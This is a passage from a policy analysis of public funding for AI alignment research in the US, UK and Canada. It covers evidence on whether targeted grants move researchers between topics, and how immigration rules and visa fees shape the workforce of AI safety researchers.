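UKRI spends some money on safety even though it has no separate budget for it. York's doctoral centre, for example, received about £10 million if UKRI divided the money for its second round of centres equally. Alignment researchers can also apply for ordinary grants outside the AI programme. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the part of UKRI that funds most computer science, has £1,170 million over the four years for research that applicants propose themselves. The amounts that go to AI and to safety will depend on who applies.

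The government may also think UKRI can leave alignment to the AI Security Institute, a specialist body with better access to frontier models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute's testing and research, but did not state over how many years. However, UKRI pays for most of the country's publicly funded doctorates in AI. If its programmes leave alignment to the institute, the institute will have fewer trained people to hire and fewer university groups to fund.

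### Canada, and the programmes side by side

Canada has a separate public budget for AI safety. In 2024, its federal government announced a C$2.4 billion package for AI, including about C$2 billion for computing power. Another C$50 million over five years, about 2% of the package, was for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs part of the institute's research programme. It also runs the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, which supports established researchers at the country's three national AI institutes. These researchers are chosen for excellence in AI as a whole, so they can work on safety but do not have to.

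| Programme | Sum | Years | Restriction on topic | Safety share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, AI grants from the computing directorate | $342 million in the 2024 plan | share measured for 2018–2022 | AI | about 8%; 10–15% for trustworthy AI |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | 2023–2024 | Demonstrable safety of learning systems | all; about 18% close to alignment |
| NSF, all AI | $655 million requested | 2026 | AI, including its use in other sciences | not published |
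| UKRI, AI programme | £1,584 million | 2026–2030 | Six priorities | not published |
| UKRI, Turing AI Fellows | over £39 million | announced 2026 | Mostly AI in other disciplines | not published |
| UK, Alignment Project | over £27 million | first round | Alignment | all |
| UK, addition for the AI Security Institute | £120 million | not stated | AI capabilities and risks | most or all |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | five years from 2024 | AI safety | all |

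The dedicated research programmes are small in all three countries. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was about 1.3% of NSF's AI spending, Canada's institute is about 2% of the 2024 package, and the Alignment Project's first round equals 1.7% of UKRI's AI programme. These percentages are only loosely comparable because Canada's package was mostly for computers, and the Alignment Project's money is separate from UKRI's programme and came partly from companies and philanthropists.

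Percentages this low could rise substantially at modest cost. If NSF earmarked 5% of $800 million, safety research would get $40 million a year. On the earlier assumptions about costs, that would support about 270 students and postdocs at any one time, twice the 130 or so full-time equivalents in university groups on the 2025 list of safety organisations. In Britain, 5% of UKRI's AI programme would be £79 million over four years, nearly three times the Alignment Project's first round. Either sum would increase the number of safety researchers only if it attracted enough capable applicants who would otherwise have worked on something else.

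## Whether researchers move when governments fund alignment work

Scientists change topics to get funding, but usually not by much, and many return to their old topics when the funding ends. The evidence comes mostly from studies in medicine, energy and engineering that compare what scientists published before and after a funder asked for work on a particular subject. Grants earmarked for alignment are too recent to study this way, so these other fields are the best guide to what such grants can do.

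### The price of a change of direction

Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) estimates how much funding it takes to get a medical researcher to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepts proposals on any health topic, but it also issues requests for applications, which are one-time competitions with money set aside for a topic the agency chooses. Scientists can ignore these requests and enter the open competition instead. Myers used data on who applied to which request to infer what draws scientists away from their own plans.

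The data cover about 140,000 scientists and 20.2 million scientist-request pairs. On average, a pair had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of resulting in an application. To measure how far a scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of the request with the scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm for finding related medical articles. The algorithm gives two documents a high score when they share many terms, and rare terms count for more, so two texts that both discuss the Zika virus are closer than two that both discuss infection.

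The model treats the chance of applying as a sum:

chance of applying = F(similarity) + G(money on offer) + δ × (expected competitors) + other factors

Here δ is negative because competition discourages people from applying. The expected number of competitors is hard to measure because a request on an attractive subject draws many applicants for reasons that don't appear in the data. Using the actual number of applicants would therefore overstate the effect of money. Myers instead predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and the known features of the request, added up those chances to estimate the expected number of competitors, and ran the model again with that estimate.

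In one version of the results, a scientist whose past work was one standard deviation closer to the request was 0.175 percentage points more likely to apply. Raising the money on offer by one standard deviation added 0.041 points. Both effects are large compared with the average chance of applying, 0.055%, but similarity mattered about four times as much as money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

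Comparing the two effects, Myers estimates that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to move a researcher's work by one standard deviation. An early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV.

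NIH paid far less than that. Its targeted grants were about 9% larger in their first year than open grants in the same research area, or 22% larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. Premiums of that size would not move many people far, so the requests mainly attracted scientists whose work already fitted. But Myers found that productive scientists tended to pursue these grants, which may have more than offset the extra cost.

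Most AI researchers would probably change subjects for less money than Myers estimated for NIH-funded scientists. Individual pieces of equipment in a medical laboratory often cost more than $100,000, while someone who studies how image classifiers fail can study how language models fail with mostly the same skills and computers. NIH staff also told Myers that they use requests to fill gaps in what the agency funds. If scientists dislike those subjects and NIH offers more money for them, his estimate will be too high. Safety papers have also grown rapidly since 2023 with little earmarked funding, which suggests that people already in machine learning need little extra money to move. Moving is harder for a mathematician or an economist, who would have to learn a new literature and find collaborators in a field where few people know their work.

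### What the winners go on to publish

A scientist who wins a targeted grant may continue much the same research as before. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) compares the text of each call from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research with the papers later published by winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who hadn't applied.

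An earlier draft, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), reports effect sizes for 21 funding calls made between 2011 and 2018, on subjects from applied mathematics to materials for energy. In the five years after a call, applicants moved towards its subject by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants did. For rejected applicants alone, the figure was 11.6%. Winners and rejected applicants moved at similar rates, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

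Mancuso and Broström favour the explanation that writing a proposal changes what people want to work on. Applicants read about the subject, meet collaborators and develop ideas, which they then pursue with whatever money they can find. If so, a funder can have a considerable effect on research just by announcing a call. But the applicants may already have been turning towards the subject. To address this, Mancuso and Broström matched them with non-applicants whose papers had been about as close to the call's subject in each of the previous five years. This accounts for earlier shifts in published work, but not for plans or unfinished papers. The researchers accept that they have not definitively separated the two explanations.

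Other studies disagree about whether winning makes a difference. In Myers's NIH data, as Mancuso and Broström summarise it, winners did move further than rejected applicants, but the difference faded after five years. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, matched American scientists who had won clean-energy grants with similar scientists and found that the winners moved further towards the subject of the grant. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with targeted grants changed their interests more than those who had proposed their own topics, but both groups tended to return to their old interests when the money ended. RoRI, an institute that studies research funding,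 found no clear difference of this kind in Norway and Switzerland, according to RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*

| Study | Winners of targeted grants compared with | Did the winners move further? |
|---|---|---|
| Myers | Rejected applicants | Yes, for about five years |
| Mancuso and Broström | Rejected applicants | No |
| Popp and colleagues | Matched scientists | Yes |
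| Madsen and Nielsen | Holders of open grants | Yes, but they tended to return |
| RoRI | Holders of open grants | No clear difference |

Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants is the fairest test of a grant's effect, because both groups wanted the grant. The two studies that do this have different results, possibly because one covers medicine and the other mostly engineering and materials, and because they measure similarity differently. Comparing winners with matched scientists is more likely to show an effect, since the difference can also reflect whatever made the winners apply.

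The energy study has the most useful result for designing an alignment fund. Grant winners moved furthest under ARPA-E, a US energy department agency that explicitly tries to attract scientists new to clean energy, and less under general NSF calls. Funders can apparently attract newcomers by seeking them out, though Popp and colleagues don't claim that every agency could copy the result.

Recruiting newcomers may lower the quality of research. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that people who leave their familiar areas for targeted money could produce less influential research, and cites an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund researchers already working on it. Alignment has too few of them for that to work on a large scale. Sharing £27 million among the about 130 full-time equivalents in university groups on the 2025 list of safety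 organisations would give each more than £200,000. Even counting researchers the list misses, a much larger fund would soon have to support people new to alignment.

These studies mostly follow the senior researchers who hold the grants. The students and postdocs they hire may matter more for a talent pipeline. A professor who returns to fluid dynamics after three years of alignment work may leave behind two people with doctorates in alignment, but a study of the professor's papers would show no lasting effect. The students may instead return to fluid dynamics with their supervisor. Mancuso and Broström suggest further research on junior co-applicants.

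### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners later helped to raise the total to £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. The UK AISI announcement of the first awards reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60:

60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%

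The true success rate is slightly lower because there were more than 800 applications. Among shortlisted proposals, it was 59%. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

The funding was less tempting than it looks, so the large number of applications is weak evidence that money moves researchers easily. Myers's estimate uses expected funding, and a 7.5% chance of £450,000 is worth about £34,000. A general scheme that paid the same amount and accepted one application in four would be worth £112,500. Applicants couldn't know the odds in advance, and the project also offered computing power and help from the institute's alignment researchers. Even so, people with no prior interest in alignment had little financial reason to apply. Many of the 800 applicants probably already had an alignment idea or a project they could present as one.

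The winners' backgrounds would help to show which, but UK AISI gives no breakdown by field or by earlier work on alignment. It says that the projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. It also publishes the names, so a reader could look up what each project leader had written before July 2025.

The three projects that the institute describes in detail have different starting points. LawZero, which is building Scientist AI, was already working on safer AI, so the grant pays for more of the same work. Another project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, applies the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember and forget. People can't choose to forget in this way, so the economists have to extend the theory as well as apply it. This looks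 like a real move into alignment work, though they are bringing their existing tools.

The third is the Stanford project on optimisers. Eva Silverstein, one of its leaders, had already developed the training method with a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca. The grant will pay to test it at a meaningful scale and to find out whether it helps with alignment, which may be a new question.

In the model at the start, a grant to LawZero mainly affects retention and a grant to the economists mainly affects conversion, so they change the size of the field differently. If all 60 leaders had already been working on alignment, the money could still have produced valuable research and trained new students, but it would have converted none of the leaders. If 40 were newcomers and a quarter of them stayed, it would have added ten senior researchers. That would be expensive at £27 million, but each could supervise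 students for decades.

### Money that comes once

When it announced the awards, UK AISI said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. By August, it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on the project's page.

The change matters most to the people a grant employs. If two-thirds of the £27 million pays for staff at £100,000 a year each, it covers 180 person-years of work, or 90 people for two years. All 90 would need new funding at about the same time. Those in established safety groups may find it, but a postdoc in a mathematics department whose professor has gone back to mathematics will have to leave either the department or alignment research.

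Even short gaps in funding harm laboratories. Tham (2020), in *Science, Interrupted*, studied NIH laboratories whose grant renewals arrived late. Over the two years around a delay, they cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point, mostly by spending less on staff. Laboratories with other grants were better protected. A university group new to alignment will often have only one alignment grant, which it can't renew if the scheme has closed.

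The lack of a second round also hurts rejected applicants. The Swedish results suggest that they can shift their research nearly as far as winners, but Mancuso and Broström expect them to do it with other money, including open grants. A second round of the Alignment Project would have given the people behind its more than 700 failed applications a reason to keep working on their ideas and submit better proposals. Without one, a mathematician with a promising argument about oversight must persuade a panel of mathematicians to fund it with an ordinary mathematics grant.

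One remedy is to spend the same money more evenly. Three annual rounds of £9 million would cost the same as one of £27 million, and people could plan around them. They might not be enough, though. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) quotes a draft of Myers's paper as saying that lasting changes would probably need "much larger, sustained levels of investments". Much of the NIH evidence concerns individual calls within an agency that funds health research every year, so researchers who moved could at least expect the agency to exist when their grant ended.

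Short AI timelines are a reason for funders to spend early instead. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is right, alignment results from the next year or two are worth more than a postdoc's career in 2030. A single large funding round is a sensible way to buy research quickly but a poor way to build a profession, so a government that wants both needs to tell applicants which one it is funding.

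### AI Forge

The United States is planning a faster programme, AI Forge, whose projects will last up to a year and cost between $750,000 and $3 million, or sometimes more. It is a joint effort by DARPA, the defence department's research agency, and NSF, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. It covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, all of which most people count as AI safety research.

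DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute. This figure is not comparable with the 800 applications to the Alignment Project, because each university could send only one response, with the approval of a senior official such as its provost, and responding committed nobody to a project. Still, the responses show that well over a hundred American universities think they have something to offer or don't want to miss out on funding.

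The next planned steps are a request for short proposals and an event where researchers will pitch their ideas. A forum of companies, universities and government bodies, run by a non-profit, will then choose, fund and manage the projects. As of October 2026, DARPA still described the forum as something it would set up and listed no awards on the programme's page.

A one-year project would employ between five and 20 people, on the cost assumptions used earlier for NSF's safety programme. That is a large team for a university to form quickly. A doctoral student needs a topic for several years, so most of the posts will probably suit postdocs, engineers and students who already have other funding. Professors who already work on interpretability can start immediately, but a year is so short that those new to the field will struggle to finish anything. The Alignment Project at least drew in economists,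 whereas AI Forge seems more likely to give existing groups more to do, unless it deliberately recruits outsiders as ARPA-E does.

Its stated purpose also differs from that of an alignment fund. The programme's working hypothesis is that research in these areas can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, especially for national security. DARPA wants systems that are more reliable, easier for operators to understand and harder for adversaries to interfere with. Much of this would also help with alignment, but a programme with this purpose will naturally favour problems that stop an agency from using AI now. A proposal to study a flaw that appears only in much more capable systems may look less urgent, because the flaw doesn't delay any current purchase.

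In the conference counts, control meant using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, but AI Forge sums up its control research as ensuring reliable performance. A professor who has worked on reliable software for years could apply under that heading without changing topic or misdescribing their work. If AI Forge later reports 20 projects on control, readers will need to check how many concern a model that might work against its users.

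The programme could still have a lasting effect through the people who take part. Frontier companies helped to define the research problems, and DARPA hopes universities, companies and government will exchange more staff and ideas. Some students may get to study the internals of a frontier model when they otherwise never would have. Tracking whether they stay in safety research would be useful from the start, since the projects last one year and the first participants will leave very soon.

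### Moving or relabelling

The main objection to earmarked funding is that applicants relabel their existing research as alignment work. An optimisation researcher might add a paragraph about misaligned systems to a grant application, win an alignment grant and publish the papers they had already planned. The funder would then count them as a new alignment researcher even though their work hadn't changed.

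Relabelling raises the cost of each additional research project. If half of the Alignment Project's 60 projects would have gone ahead in the same form without its funding, the £27 million bought 30 additional projects at £900,000 each. If three-quarters would have, it bought 15 at £1.8 million each. In either case, the money spent on relabelled projects would free other funds for the same researchers, who could spend them on any topic.

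Evidence from other fields suggests that funding changes project descriptions more than it changes the research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares health programmes in the European Union and the United States. Project descriptions show that changes in funding policy clearly altered which projects funders chose, but the effect on the resulting papers was more moderate. Some of that gap arises because research rarely goes to plan, and some may arise because researchers relabelled work they would have done anyway.

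The Norwegian and Swiss results are similar. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but the researchers' wider output shifted no more than it did under open funding. This could happen if researchers kept writing their usual mix of papers and credited each funder in the ones that suited it. RoRI doesn't draw that conclusion and notes that targeted programmes vary widely. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, which adds a third funder, covers 100 such programmes and more than 10,000 grants, so an average could easily hide a few programmes that worked well.

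Mancuso and Broström think relabelling is less of a problem in targeted calls than in open ones, because it is harder to fit existing work to a narrow call. That depends on how narrow the call is. The Alignment Project invited researchers from computer science to cognitive science, and a call broad enough to attract economists can also attract people who don't intend to move into alignment. The institute had some protection against this because it judged every application on relevance. Its staff also worked with the 101 shortlisted applicants on how their projects would help with alignment before expert reviewers saw the full proposals, which would have been difficult for applicants who had only adopted the field's vocabulary.

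To tell whether a researcher has moved into alignment, an evaluator should look at everything the researcher publishes, including papers that don't mention the grant. Searching acknowledgements is the easiest way to find a programme's papers, but the Norwegian and Swiss results show that it would be a misleading measure of change. Suppose a professor publishes ten papers a year, none of them on alignment. The professor has partly moved if three are now on alignment and the other seven continue as before, but not if three papers of the old kind now simply contain the word "alignment".

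Telling those cases apart requires a measure that is hard to fake. The American and Swedish studies used text similarity, which can change when only the vocabulary does. Madsen and Nielsen grouped papers by their citations, so a paper on optimisers that cites the same work as its predecessors will stay in its old group however its abstract is worded. But this measure can miss real moves, because economists who apply their theory to AI oversight will still mostly cite economics. Expert readers would have to settle the doubtful cases, which is feasible for 60 projects. They could ask whether each paper tests anything about alignment, and whether its conclusions would change if every mention of alignment were removed.

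Code, talks and preprints from before July 2025 would show how much of a project already existed. The application form could also ask what applicants would do without the grant, although they have an obvious reason to say they would work on something else. Several years later, an evaluator could check whether the project leaders still worked on alignment after the funding ended, and where their students and postdocs went.

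The 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out are the best available comparison because they wanted to do alignment research, reviewers took them seriously, and they had similar help with their plans. But the groups are small. If about half of all these applicants were working on alignment in 2029, a difference between the groups of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The winners also had stronger proposals, so an evaluator would need to adjust for the reviewers' scores.

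UK AISI could also use the same 41 proposals to estimate how much of the research would have happened anyway. In two or three years, it could ask the applicants whether they had carried out the project with other money. If 30 had, most of the 60 winners probably could have too, since their proposals were stronger. If only five had, relabelling would be unlikely to explain most of the funded work, because people who were going to do the research regardless would have done it.

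## What immigration rules select for

Grants and doctoral places help only people who can legally live and work in the country that funds them. Groups that win alignment grants may well want to hire from abroad, and immigration officials then decide who can take those jobs. They look at salaries, employers, prizes and citations far more than at an applicant's planned research.

Foreign researchers are a large part of American AI. Non-citizens earned 59% of AI-relevant doctorates in 2022, and counts of working researchers look similar. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that among researchers at American institutions with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 38% had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States.

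About 77% of foreigners who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in early 2017, according to a 2022 estimate by Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot of Georgetown University. If that rate applies to AI, then of every 100 people with new doctorates, about 45 foreigners and up to 41 Americans stay. If the rate fell to 50%, the maximum number staying would drop from 86 to about 71. The estimate predates the rules introduced since 2025 and covers many subjects, so it can't be used to judge the effect of those rules or whether safety researchers stay as often as others.

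### What each route tests

The H-1B is the main American work visa for graduates. An employer applies for it, and the job must require highly specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree in the specialty, according to the US Department of Homeland Security's rule *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025). Jobs training more capable models and jobs testing whether models deceive people would both normally qualify. The law allows 65,000 new H-1B workers a year, plus 20,000 with American master's degrees or doctorates. Universities, their affiliated nonprofits, and nonprofit or government research organisations can hire outside this cap.

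The O-1A is for people with "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics. Applicants without a major international prize need at least three of eight kinds of evidence, including scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance, reviewing other people's work, an essential job at a distinguished organisation, and high pay. The EB-1A has a similar list of ten, but it leads to permanent residence and applicants can file for themselves.

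The national interest waiver also leads to permanent residence. It lets people with an advanced degree or exceptional ability apply without the usual job offer if their work has "substantial merit and national importance", they are well placed to advance it, and the country would benefit from waiving the requirement. In 2022 the immigration service told its officers to recognise the value of advanced degrees in critical and emerging technologies. The White House's list of those technologies, updated in February 2024, included tools for improving AI safety, trust and security. It also included deep learning, reinforcement learning and foundation models, so a capability researcher could rely on the list as easily as an alignment researcher.

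Britain's Global Talent visa requires an eligible prize or an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society. Researchers can get a simplified endorsement if they work on a large enough grant from an approved funder. Canada's Global Talent Stream lets employers hire quickly for listed occupations, including several in computing, or bring in specialists referred by a partner organisation. China's K visa, which began in October 2025, is for young people who have science or technology degrees or hold teaching or research posts in those fields. It doesn't require a Chinese employer.

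| Route | Main test | Employer required | AI safety named |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, H-1B | Graduate-level occupation; wage affects the lottery | Yes | No |
| US, O-1A | Major prize, or three of eight kinds of evidence | Yes, or an agent | No |
| US, EB-1A | Major prize, or three of ten kinds of evidence | No | No |
| US, national interest waiver | Importance of the work and ability to advance it | No | Only on the 2024 technology list |
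| UK, Global Talent | Prize or endorsement | Not usually | No |
| Canada, Global Talent Stream | Listed occupation or referred specialist | Yes | No |
| China, K visa | Science or technology background | No | No |

For every route except the H-1B, these are the criteria as they stood in 2025.

### American changes since 2025

In September 2025 the president announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 per worker. According to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, the government narrowed the fee a month later to workers outside the United States. An employer owed the fee for a researcher hired from Toronto, but not for a foreign student who graduated in California and took a job there.

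Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but in June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts ruled that it was a tax Congress had never authorised. University of Michigan (2026) told its staff that the government could charge the fee again from 12 June while an appeals court considered whether to suspend that ruling. On 24 July, the appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. Raymond (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* that few employers had ever paid the fee.

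The president then extended the fee for another year (Reuters, *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, a judge in a third case blocked it because the government had not followed proper rulemaking procedure. AIP reported in late November that DHS had suspended the fee while the cases continue. Employers can therefore hire from abroad without paying it for now, but an appeal could bring it back before a new recruit arrives.

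The government has also changed the lottery it runs when employers want more H-1B workers than the cap allows. Since February 2026, an applicant's chance has depended on how the salary compares with others in the same occupation and area. DHS sorts salaries into four levels. Applicants at the highest level get four entries, and those at the lowest get one. If a single entry has a 30% chance of winning, the chance with *w* entries is roughly

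1 − 0.7^w

which gives 51% for two entries, 66% for three and 76% for four. The advantage therefore shrinks when the odds are good for everyone.

The odds did improve in the first weighted lottery. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reports that employers registered 211,600 people, down from 343,981 the year before. With 85,000 places in both years, places per registration rose from 0.25 to 0.40. The share of winners with American advanced degrees rose from 57% to 71.5%, and only 17.7% of winning registrations were at the lowest wage level.

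The $100,000 fee was in force at the time, so it is hard to say how much of this the weighting caused. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) mentions a 92% fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, which probably helped AI researchers of every kind by reducing competition.

Several proposals would raise costs much further:

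| Measure | Who would pay or gain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Employers hiring from abroad | Suspended; appeals pending |
| Lottery weighted by wage | Applicants with higher wages for their occupation and area gain | In force since February 2026 |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Employers subject to the cap | Proposed in August 2026 |
| Fees of $70,000 and $30,000 on graduates' work permission | Foreign graduates or their employers | Proposed in October 2026 |
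| Higher minimum wages for H-1B workers | Employers paying near the minimum | Under way since 2025 |

The $103,265 proposal matters most for new researchers. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) calculates the fee by dividing $8.8 billion of immigration costs across government by 85,000 workers. DHS assumes that employers will still fill every place, which seems optimistic because so few paid the 2025 fee, although they could avoid that one by hiring someone already in the country. The new fee has no such exception, so it would also apply to foreign students who finish an American doctorate and join a company. AIP expects legal challenges to this fee too, partly because DHS relies on a novel reading of the law.

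The October proposal would affect the same students earlier. Most foreign graduates first work under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which allows a period of employment on a student visa, with an extension for science and engineering. If the government adopted everything as proposed, new fees could total $203,265 for a graduate who used both periods and then moved to an H-1B at a company. Universities could avoid much of this by sponsoring the graduate for an H-1B immediately, because they can apply at any time of year.

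### Whether neutral rules leave the mix alone

None of these rules mentions alignment, but they can indirectly change the fraction of AI researchers who work on safety. People who study different topics often have different salaries, employers and publication records, so a rule that tests any of these can admit researchers on some topics at higher rates than others. In the model at the start, a route that admits everyone at the same rate changes only N, the number of AI researchers.

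Suppose that 5% of the AI researchers in a lottery work on safety. If safety researchers and everyone else have the same spread of wages, 5% of the winners will work on safety. If every safety researcher has one entry and everyone else has three, using the chances above, safety researchers' share of the winners falls to 2.3%. If safety researchers have three entries and everyone else has one, it rises to about 10%. These cases are extreme, but they show that a rule that doesn't mention research fields can still favour one.

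The direction of the effect is uncertain. Safety researchers at frontier labs probably have much the same wage levels as their colleagues, and those at universities don't enter the lottery. New graduates at small organisations subject to the cap are the most likely to lose out. Wage levels roughly track experience and responsibility, so someone with an excellent thesis on reward hacking can start near the bottom, while a frontier lab can lift a similar graduate to the top level by paying more. Bloomberg Law's *Final Rule to Revamp H-1B Visa Lottery Under White House Review* (2025) reports a related objection from employer groups, that the weighting would undercut the government's aim of giving places to the most valuable workers.

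The O-1A and EB-1A may also disadvantage some safety researchers because scholarly articles count as evidence, and much safety work never appears in one. Somebody who tests models for a government institute may have influenced several releases but have few citations. Lawyers can present such work as an original contribution, but they must persuade an officer that it was of major significance. High pay and an essential job at a famous organisation also count, and both are easier to show for someone at a frontier lab than for someone at a five-person nonprofit.

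This handicap affects researchers in ordinary university groups less, and they probably write most of the conference papers on safety. Like capability researchers, they have publications, citations and reviewing experience, so a citation test is probably close to neutral between topics for them. It mainly selects for seniority, which favours a professor who recently turned to alignment over a student who has studied nothing else.

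The national interest waiver may slightly favour safety researchers, because applicants must explain why their work matters to the country, which is straightforward for research on detecting sabotage by AI systems. But capability researchers can argue that their work helps the United States compete with China, which officers may find at least as persuasive. The waiver is also slow for many of the people who most need it, because annual limits by country of birth create long queues for permanent residence among Indian and Chinese applicants.

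### What one hire costs

Critics of the $100,000 fee argued that it would shut out organisations with little money. *Updates on the two lawsuits against the $100,000 fee* (2025), by the American immigration law firm Jackson Hertogs, notes that many states supported this argument in court on behalf of nonprofits and schools. By this argument, high fees favour frontier labs over the university groups and small nonprofits where much safety research takes place. Whether that is right depends on the fee and on the nonprofit's legal status.

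The table shows the cost of hiring one researcher beyond the usual $2,000 to $5,000. None of these charges applies in December 2026.

| Employer | Researcher now lives | Lottery | Under the 2025 fee | Under the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Abroad | Yes | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Frontier lab | In the US on a student visa | Yes | None | $103,265 |
| University or nonprofit research organisation | Abroad | No | $100,000 | None |
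| University or nonprofit research organisation | In the US on a student visa | No | None | None |
| Other nonprofit, or safety start-up | Abroad | Yes | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Other nonprofit, or safety start-up | In the US on a student visa | Yes | None | $103,265 |

If both fees were in force, a company hiring from abroad would have to pay both.

The 2025 fee had no general exemption for universities, as AIP points out, so a professor with an alignment grant would have needed $100,000 to bring in a postdoc from Oxford. On the earlier assumption that a postdoc costs $100,000 a year, the fee would have equaled a year of the postdoc's cost. The 2026 proposal exempts universities entirely. A frontier lab would pay $103,265 for a new graduate whom a university could hire at the old price.

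DHS proposes to exempt nonprofit research organisations from the charge, partly because it has given them relief from other fees, but nonprofits subject to the cap would still have to pay. Since January 2025, a nonprofit has qualified as a research organisation if research is one of its fundamental activities. A nonprofit whose staff publish on interpretability should have a good case. One that mainly advises lawmakers, runs training programmes or campaigns for regulation may not. A safety start-up that sells its evaluations cannot qualify because it isn't a nonprofit.

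The fee is a much heavier burden for organisations outside the exemption than for a frontier lab. As a hypothetical example, suppose a small nonprofit pays a researcher $150,000 a year and a frontier lab pays $600,000. Over a three-year visa, the fee would add 23% to the nonprofit's salary bill for the researcher and 6% to the lab's. If the nonprofit spends $2 million a year, the fee would also take up about 5% of its annual budget. The lab would probably have better odds in the lottery too, because it pays more. An employer that loses the lottery wouldn't owe the fee, which is due only with the full petition that winners can file.

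The rules also affect what researchers do next. Once an H-1B worker has counted against the cap, they can generally change employers without entering the lottery again, and the proposed fee would not apply. A nonprofit could therefore recruit a foreign researcher from a frontier lab fairly cheaply. But a postdoc who came through a university's exemption has not counted against the cap, so a nonprofit without an exemption would have to win a place in the lottery and pay $103,265 to hire them.

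The proposed fee would make it cheap for a small nonprofit to recruit someone from a frontier lab into alignment but expensive to keep a postdoc who trained in alignment at a university. The postdoc could stay in academia, but permanent posts there are scarce. Outside academia, frontier labs are best able to pay, and the postdoc's work at one would depend on the lab's priorities.

The proposal would not necessarily lower the overall safety share. Frontier labs employ safety researchers too, and universities, which would gain an advantage, also do a great deal of capability and application research. Calculating the exact effect would require knowing the safety share among foreign recruits at each kind of employer. Lottery registration collects an occupation and a wage level, which can't distinguish an alignment researcher from someone who makes training cheaper. DHS could add a question about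 research area for AI jobs, though applicants would have to trust that their answers wouldn't affect their chances.

### Moving researchers between countries

A country can raise its safety share by attracting alignment researchers from elsewhere without increasing the world's total. Suppose two countries have 10,000 AI researchers each, and 4.5% work on safety in the destination country and 1.5% in the other. These figures are close to the safety shares of American and Chinese AI articles in 2019–2024. Together the two countries have 600 safety researchers, or 3% of the total, no matter how many move from one to the other.

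| What happens | Safety share in destination | Safety share in country of origin | Safety share in both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 50 safety researchers move | 5.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 typical researchers move and keep their topics | 4.2% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 typical researchers move and adopt the destination's mix of topics | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.15% |

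If fifty safety researchers immigrated, the destination country would look much more successful, but the same people would be doing the same work. If a thousand typical researchers immigrated and kept their topics, the share of the country's researchers who work on safety would fall. If they adopted the local mix of topics instead, the world would gain 30 safety researchers, but that share would not change. National figures are therefore a bad way to judge whether immigration policy helps with alignment.

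Researchers who migrate sometimes change topics, especially if they are young. A student who arrives to study computer vision may find a supervisor in interpretability, a reading group on alignment and several possible employers. The same student might have found none of these at home. Routes for students and postdocs are therefore more likely to raise the share of the world's AI researchers who work on safety than routes for established researchers, who already have a subject. American policy has been moving the other way. The proposed fees on graduates' first years of work would make it harder for them to stay just after choosing a topic.

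Leaving a country can also change what a researcher works on. An alignment researcher who loses the right to work in California may stop working on safety if they move to a city with no alignment group, but can continue if they join a similar group in London. For a funder concerned with alignment worldwide, Britain and Canada are useful partly as alternatives when American rules tighten.

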